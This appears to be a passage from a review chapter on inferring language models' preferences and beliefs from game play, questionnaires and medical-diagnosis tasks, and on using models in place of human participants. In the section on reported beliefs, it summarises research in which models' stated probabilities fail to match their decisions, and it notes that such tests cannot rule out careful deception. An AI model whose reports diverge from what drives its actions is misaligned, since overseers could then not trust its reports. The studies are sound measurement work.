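where $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the environmental score. The altruism parameter $a$ is the partner's share of the weight on money. A negative $w_q$ means that the model likes inequality. The sizes of the three weights must add up to 1, since choices alone can't separate their scale from β.

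The behavioural model allows for several faults at once:

$$P(x|s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(x|s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(x|s)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}.$$

The model lapses with probability ε and picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Otherwise, it plans one round ahead with probability ω, or to the end of the game with probability 1 − ω. Both kinds of planning use the softmax rule with precision β and a bonus for repeating the previous choice. Planning to the end of the game also uses a discount factor γ.

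Suppose that each token in the common fund returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and that the partner copies the player's previous move. Contributing a token loses the player 0.4 this round. A player who considers only this round, and cares only about how much money the two players receive, will contribute only if $a$ is above a third. But a selfish player who plans ahead will also contribute, because the partner will then contribute an extra token next round, which returns 0.8 to the player. An observer who assumed that this player was short-sighted would mistake selfishness for altruism. The last round can distinguish the two, because the partner can no longer reciprocate and only an altruist has a reason to contribute.

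Abels and colleagues therefore inferred the preferences and the faults together, using a random-walk method like Ramachandran and Amir's to sample from their joint posterior. The prior favoured careful, far-sighted play, so faults became probable only when the observed play supported them. Averaging over the sampled faults gives preference estimates that account for uncertainty about the faults.

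#### How well the method recovered instructed preferences

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 instructions describing different priorities. Of these, 23 correspond to definite weights, which serve as known answers. For each instruction, every model played each game about 1,400 times. The models also answered 15 questionnaires, for example about dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving them up to retire emission permits. Ten were established tests from economics and psychology, and the researchers designed the other five. The table gives average estimates for some of the instructed values.

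| Instructed value | Inferred from games | Inferred from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Weight on money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight on inequality −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Weight on environment 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The method easily distinguished opposite extremes but did much worse with moderate instructions. In the games, instructed weights of a third and a half on money gave almost the same estimate. Across all the preference dimensions, instructed and inferred values correlated at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when the instructed values are widely spread.

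The 0.76 for the environment includes an estimate of only 0.42 from the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely there, the behavioural model may be wrong, or the game may reveal less about this weight. A recovery test on synthetic agents playing the same game could check the last explanation.

#### Ignoring the faults

Abels and colleagues also fitted preferences on the assumption that the models planned perfectly and almost never made mistakes, setting β at 10,000. In the last round of the example, with outcomes counted in units of ten tokens, the odds against a selfish player contributing one token are then $e^{400}$ to 1. One token contributed by mistake would therefore rule out pure selfishness, and the fit would need weights that made the mistake look optimal.

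This version predicted held-out choices worse than the joint model on most measures. The researchers report the loss of predictive accuracy but not any change in the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how badly the faults would have distorted the inferred preferences.

Letting the weights differ from the instructions also improved prediction, even when the researchers refitted the faults. The differences therefore seem systematic, though flexible weights can also compensate for errors in the behavioural model. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and faults jointly doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

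#### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

When the models weren't told what to value, their questionnaire answers implied that they cared about the recipient's money roughly as much as their own. But in all three games, their inferred altruism was close to zero. In the games they also put less weight on the environment than their questionnaire answers implied. Limited planning can't explain the whole gap, because in the last round, with nothing left to plan, the models still earned more for themselves than those answers predicted.

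Estimates transferred better between games. Without refitting, a model estimated from one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an optimal planner with the instructed preferences. But Abels and colleagues transferred the fault parameters along with the preferences, and a language model that repeats itself or lapses in one game may well do so in the next. The successful transfer is therefore evidence for the estimated preferences and fault parameters only in combination.

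### Preferences that do not work as incentives

People usually work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this holds for seven language models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. The values they fitted to the outcomes correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

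The models then did writing tasks framed as competitions, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Entries written for an outcome the writer had ranked highly won 51.2% of decided comparisons against entries written for one it had ranked low. The 95% interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes the 50% expected by chance. The inferred preferences therefore failed this transfer test, although they had passed a demanding held-out test.

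The models could write better. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary ones. What the sponsor would fund also affected the entries, which got worse when the cause was harmful. However, the researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may reflect a trained reluctance to assist with harm.

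A sceptic could reply that the models preferred the outcomes but didn't believe in the sponsor. With a human subject, an experimenter can settle this doubt by handing over the money. The method in the café example infers a belief from responses to two kinds of payment, so it can't be used on a model without a payment that the model demonstrably wants and expects to receive.

### Whether reported beliefs agree with decisions

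In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test a model's reported beliefs without knowing its preferences. They described patients to a model and asked in one conversation for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Using separate conversations kept the stated probability from influencing the decision, as stating a belief can do in people. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or crying. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

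If a reported probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should add nothing to that probability. Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. It diagnoses 40 of them, including 20 who are ill, and rules out illness in the other 60, including 10 who are ill. The patients it diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as those it ruled out, so its decisions used information that the reported 30% left out. A strong preference for avoiding missed diagnoses can't explain this difference, because it would apply equally to every patient with the same reported probability. Using the decision as well as the report reduces the squared error in forecasting illness from 0.21 to 0.18, about 13%.

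All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. In a forecast like the one in the example, adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. A model would also fail if it rounded every probability to the nearest 10% or reported a slightly different number each time, so a failure needn't mean that the model is withholding information.

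The second test is whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six showed no reversal but no clear increase at every step, and in the remaining one, Llama's decisions about fever moved in the opposite direction. So the reports had some connection to the decisions, but an observer who treated them as the model's full beliefs would misread some of its choices.

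Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passing both tests is indistinguishable, in that task, from a roughly rational agent that believes what it reports. The tests can't rule out careful deception. They also can't show what the agent wants, because they allow it any preferences over diagnoses and outcomes.

### Language models in place of human participants

If a language model chose as people do, researchers could use it to test an inference method cheaply before recruiting anyone. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents, each with an exploitable pattern. Four language models then played the same opponents under instructions based on those given to the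 people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against opponents with fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, although people who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to find simple programs that predicted each player's moves. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move, while the Gemini programs counted how often one move followed another. If an opponent usually plays rock, then paper, then scissors, each move is equally common, so the first kind of count doesn't help predict the next move, but the second does. Wang and colleagues present the programs only as hypotheses about how the players choose.

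Even after the researchers refitted the parameters, the program for people predicted the language models' choices worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's choices worse than the program for people did. An inference method with an excellent model of Gemini's behaviour could therefore still be misspecified for people.

#### Agreement on average

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies of language models in strategic games, though at least two of the studies had no human participants. Some report that models behave much like people. Mei and colleagues compared GPT models with 88,595 people and found that the models' average behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person. Other studies report large differences. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's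 dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

Language models can agree closely with people simply because of which models were available when a study was done. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a shorter rock-paper-scissors game in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people, whereas the best models in their own study did better than people. A model of intermediate ability might have matched the human win rate without playing as people do. Teo's review also describes one study in which GPT-3.5 bargained much as people do and GPT-4 was more strictly rational, and another in which stronger reasoning moved models towards the theoretical solution and away from human results.

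Teo proposes that the gap arises because human choices equal a textbook solution plus a correction due to limited thinking, while language models reproduce only the textbook solution. The evidence in the review doesn't fit this well, because GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect.

#### Spread, inconsistency and bias

A model can match the average of a varied group without resembling anyone in it. Teo cites a study of simulated markets in which language models varied less than people.

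Too little variation among simulated participants would make pooling look safe, because one reward function fits a group of near-identical participants well. It would also distort a hierarchical model's estimates. In the earlier example, the group's standard deviation was 0.8, and the model moved one person's estimate from 1.39 to 0.95. If a researcher had taken the standard deviation from simulated participants who varied half as much, the model would have moved her estimate to 0.68, treating most of her difference from the group average as noise.

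A hundred runs of one model with the same prompt are more like a hundred answers from one person than answers from a hundred people. Telling each run to play a different character adds variety, but Abels and colleagues' results suggest that moderate characters may be too similar to each other. Their models also behaved less consistently across settings than people seem to. The models' questionnaire answers poorly predicted how they played, although Abels and colleagues note that such questionnaires do predict people's choices when money is at stake.

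Repeated runs of a language model can't reproduce the inconsistency of people who return week after week. Schurr and colleagues' participants had practised and were in different moods from one session to the next, while a model in a fresh conversation retains nothing from earlier sessions. Abels and colleagues cite studies in which models' choices changed instead with the order of the options and how the researcher asked the question.

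Language models share some human biases. The programs for people, for both Gemini models and for GPT OSS 120B all included a tendency to repeat the previous move. Teo reports that GPT-4 showed the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder is the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. But sharing a bias with people isn't enough to make a model a good substitute for them if the bias differs in strength. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung and others that found stronger biases in models' moral decisions than in people's.

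Further training can bring models' answers closer to people's. Teo cites work by Kolluri and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on past social-science experiments made its answers 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. This improvement is relative to the model's starting point, so it doesn't show how far the model's answers still are from people's.

#### What a successful validation establishes

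A method that correctly predicts simulated participants works on behaviour produced by that model with those prompts. This can be a harder test than one on formula-based agents, because the researcher didn't write the rule that generated the choices. But that also means the researcher doesn't know the true reward. Scoring the method against the instructions assumes that the model followed them. If the models in the shared-resource game actually gave the environment a weight of 0.42 when told to care only about it (a weight of 1), a method that inferred their preferences perfectly would score an error of 0.58.
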